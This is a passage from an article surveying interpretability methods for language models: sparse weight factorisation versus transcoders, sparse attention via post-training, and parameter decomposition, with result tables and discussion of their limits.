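2. Keep A's largest entries, up to its share of K, and set the rest to zero.
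3. Update a correction term that pulls the next least-squares solution towards the sparse one, and repeat these steps a few times.
4. Do the same for B with A fixed, then alternate between the two.
5. Stop changing which entries are zero, and refit the remaining values of one matrix.

The method needs very little text. The table shows results from Yan and colleagues, who replaced one MLP output matrix in each model and set K to half the number of weights in W. The transcoders in this comparison also approximate only that matrix, although transcoders usually approximate a whole MLP layer.

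| Model | Text for factorisation | Change in loss | Text for transcoder | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 16,384 tokens | +0.0009 | 2.0 million tokens | +0.0005 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,048 tokens | +0.0007 | 25.2 million tokens | +0.0015 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2,048 tokens | −0.0004 | 134.2 million tokens | +0.0004 |

AB can be quite different from W even when the loss barely changes. In GPT-2 small, when K was a quarter of the number of weights, the difference between AB and W was 41.5% of the size of W, but the loss rose by only 0.008. A large model may hardly depend on the exact values in any one matrix.

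### How small the factorised circuits are

Yan and colleagues ranked units by their estimated effect on a task, kept the highest-ranked ones and ablated the rest. In the single-matrix tests, the factorised circuits reached the same sufficiency and necessity as transcoder circuits with fewer edges. The most striking difference was on the task of choosing a later year in GPT-2 small, where keeping the full preference for valid years under zero ablation took 12,303 edges with the factorised matrix and 184,320 with a transcoder of 3,072 features.

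That 15-fold gap overstates the difference in how much a person has to read. Every transcoder feature connects to all 3,072 inputs and all 768 outputs, so 184,320 edges amount to 48 features. The factorised units average 768 edges each, which suggests a circuit of about 16 units. This comparison also uses the sparser factorisation, which is less accurate than the transcoder. Hundreds of connections per unit is also far more than the few dozen per neuron in OpenAI's weight-sparse models.

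The factorised circuits had a less clear advantage when the comparison covered a whole MLP layer of GPT-2 small, the usual setting for transcoders. They often needed fewer edges to reach the same necessity, but a transcoder with 24,576 features was competitive on sufficiency and on the number of units.

The sparse connections seem to matter. Yan and colleagues also factorised the GPT-2 matrix exactly, using two methods that give dense factors, and the resulting circuits needed more edges than the sparse ones. When they counted units instead of edges, the dense factors were competitive on some tasks.

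Replacing every attention and MLP matrix in GPT-2 small was harder because errors build up from layer to layer. With 26.8 million nonzero weights, about 32% of the original number, the loss was 3.90. Fine-tuning the nonzero values lowered it to 3.44. A sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45 using 2.88 billion tokens, compared with 20.6 million for factorisation and fine-tuning. The smaller count excludes the tokens OpenAI used to train the original weights. The model trained from scratch was also only partway through its training schedule, and it was about 300 times as dense as the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues.

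There is little evidence yet that the units are readable. GPT-5.5 labelled six units from the circuit for choosing a later year, and four of the labels involved numbers, quantities or measurements. But the labels were based on only 2,048 tokens, and many of the passages the paper quotes are about lobsters.

In one test, the researchers used one unit's reading direction to edit the original GPT-2 matrix. For the prompt "The opposite of up is", the edit made the model favour "down" over "left" slightly more, while predictions on seven unrelated prompts hardly changed. However, they had selected the unit for this purpose, and an edit that used the prompt's own activation as its reading direction worked better.

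Yan and colleagues also warn that the factorisation isn't unique. A different text sample, starting point or value of K can give different units, so a circuit may partly reflect those choices. Researchers could check for this by training several factorisations and keeping only the units they share, as they can with transcoders.

### Making attention sparse after training

Transcoders leave attention as it is, and dense attention patterns are a large part of what makes attribution graphs hard to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* fine-tunes an existing model so that each head connects far fewer pairs of tokens. Ordinary attention weights can be tiny but never exactly zero, so the method multiplies each one by a gate that is either 0 or 1. For positions i and j, with query qᵢ and key kⱼ, the gate is open with probability

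σ(qᵢ · kⱼ)

where σ is the sigmoid function. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the next-token loss at or below a target τ. It does this by minimising

expected open gates + λ(loss − τ)

and adjusting λ along the way. When the loss is above the target, λ rises and accuracy counts for more. When the loss is below the target, λ falls and training closes more gates. Researchers therefore choose how much accuracy to give up, and training finds how sparse the attention can be.

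| Model | Original loss | Target loss | Attention connections left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

The final losses were within 0.01 of their targets. On the 64-token texts used for GPT-2, 0.22% amounts to fewer than ten connections per head, so most tokens in a given head attend to nothing.

Circuits became smaller too. The researchers looked for the fewest attention heads that could account for 90% of a model's preference for the right answer. To continue a repeated string of letters, the sparse version of GPT-2 needed 9 heads, while the original needed 61. Across all tasks and both models, sparse versions needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges.

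The team also trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2. The sparse version needed 3.4 times fewer attention heads on average to account for 90% of one feature's influence on another, and calculating this for a graph took minutes instead of hours. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse version carried 80% of the influence from features for "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than 40 in the original.

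Because there were so few heads, the researchers could also study why each one attends where it does. Graphs with frozen attention leave this out. Features for "opposite" and "large" drove the keys, and features for bracketed tokens drove the queries.

These circuits were found in the fine-tuned model, though, not the original. Training rewards the model for using fewer connections, so it may change the model's method as well as simplify it. The original needs 61 heads for the copying task, which suggests that 9 heads don't fully explain how it does the task. The approach is useful to someone willing to deploy the sparse version, which is only slightly less accurate, but it provides only hypotheses to test about the original. The MLP layers also remain dense, so explaining them still requires transcoders or some other method.

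### Splitting weights by their causal effect

Parameter decomposition splits a trained model's weights into components according to which ones matter for each input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). APD aims for components that add up to the original weights and are as simple as possible, with only a few needed for any one input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made the approach less computationally demanding by splitting each weight matrix into parts that each read from one direction and write to one direction. This method finds the parts that matter by ablating random combinations of the others.

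The latest version, in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, also searches for the most damaging combinations of parts to remove. A small network gives each part an importance g between 0 and 1 at every token. Training multiplies the part by a number between g and 1, chosen at random or to do as much damage as possible. The model's predictions must stay nearly the same, so a part with an importance of 0 must be safe to remove in any combination, while a part with an importance of 1 always stays on. This rules out the cancelling nodes seen earlier with pruned circuits.

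The researchers decomposed a 4-layer model with 67 million parameters, 28 million of them outside the embeddings. They report that their decomposition trades off sparsity and accuracy better than transcoders do, with similar readability. They also found attention computations spread over several heads, and edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emoticons.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* calls the method more or less ready for models people care about, but nobody has yet shown this at scale. When Yan and colleagues tried it on one GPT-2 matrix, the loss never got close enough to the original for a fair comparison, even after 1.6 billion tokens. They blame the method's objective, which targets the model's predictions instead of the matrix's output, but this can't fully explain the result because the method also did worst on the predictions. A commenter on the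 announcement was concerned that the method relies on each part mattering for only a few tokens, while the circuits most worth understanding may be active on many.

### Which model the explanation describes

| Approach | What changes in the dense model | What researchers train or fit | Largest test | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | Nothing | A sparse model and its bridges | 4 layers | Two hand-picked channels steer the dense model |
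| Sparse factorisation | Approximate matrices replace the originals | Two sparse factors per matrix, plus fine-tuning for a whole model | One matrix of a 27-billion-parameter model, or all of GPT-2 small's layers | Small circuits in the replacement |
| Sparse attention | Fine-tuning closes most attention connections | The model itself | 7 billion parameters | Small circuits at nearly the original loss |
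| Parameter decomposition | Nothing, since the parts add up to the original weights | The parts and a network that rates their importance | 67 million parameters | Predictions under random and adversarial ablation, and a manual edit |

Researchers have applied factorisation and sparse attention to the largest models, but most of the evidence comes from modified versions of those models. A researcher who finds a circuit in a modified model still has to test it in the original. This would be fairly simple for sparse attention, because the heads stay in the same positions and researchers could ablate the same heads in both versions.

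Bridges and parameter decomposition aim to explain the original model, but their training is much harder to scale. A bridged sparse model needs the same extra compute as any other weight-sparse model. Gao and colleagues suggest reducing this compute by training the sparse model only on a narrow set of tasks that matter for safety, such as those involving deception or refusal, so that it would have to match the dense model only on those tasks.
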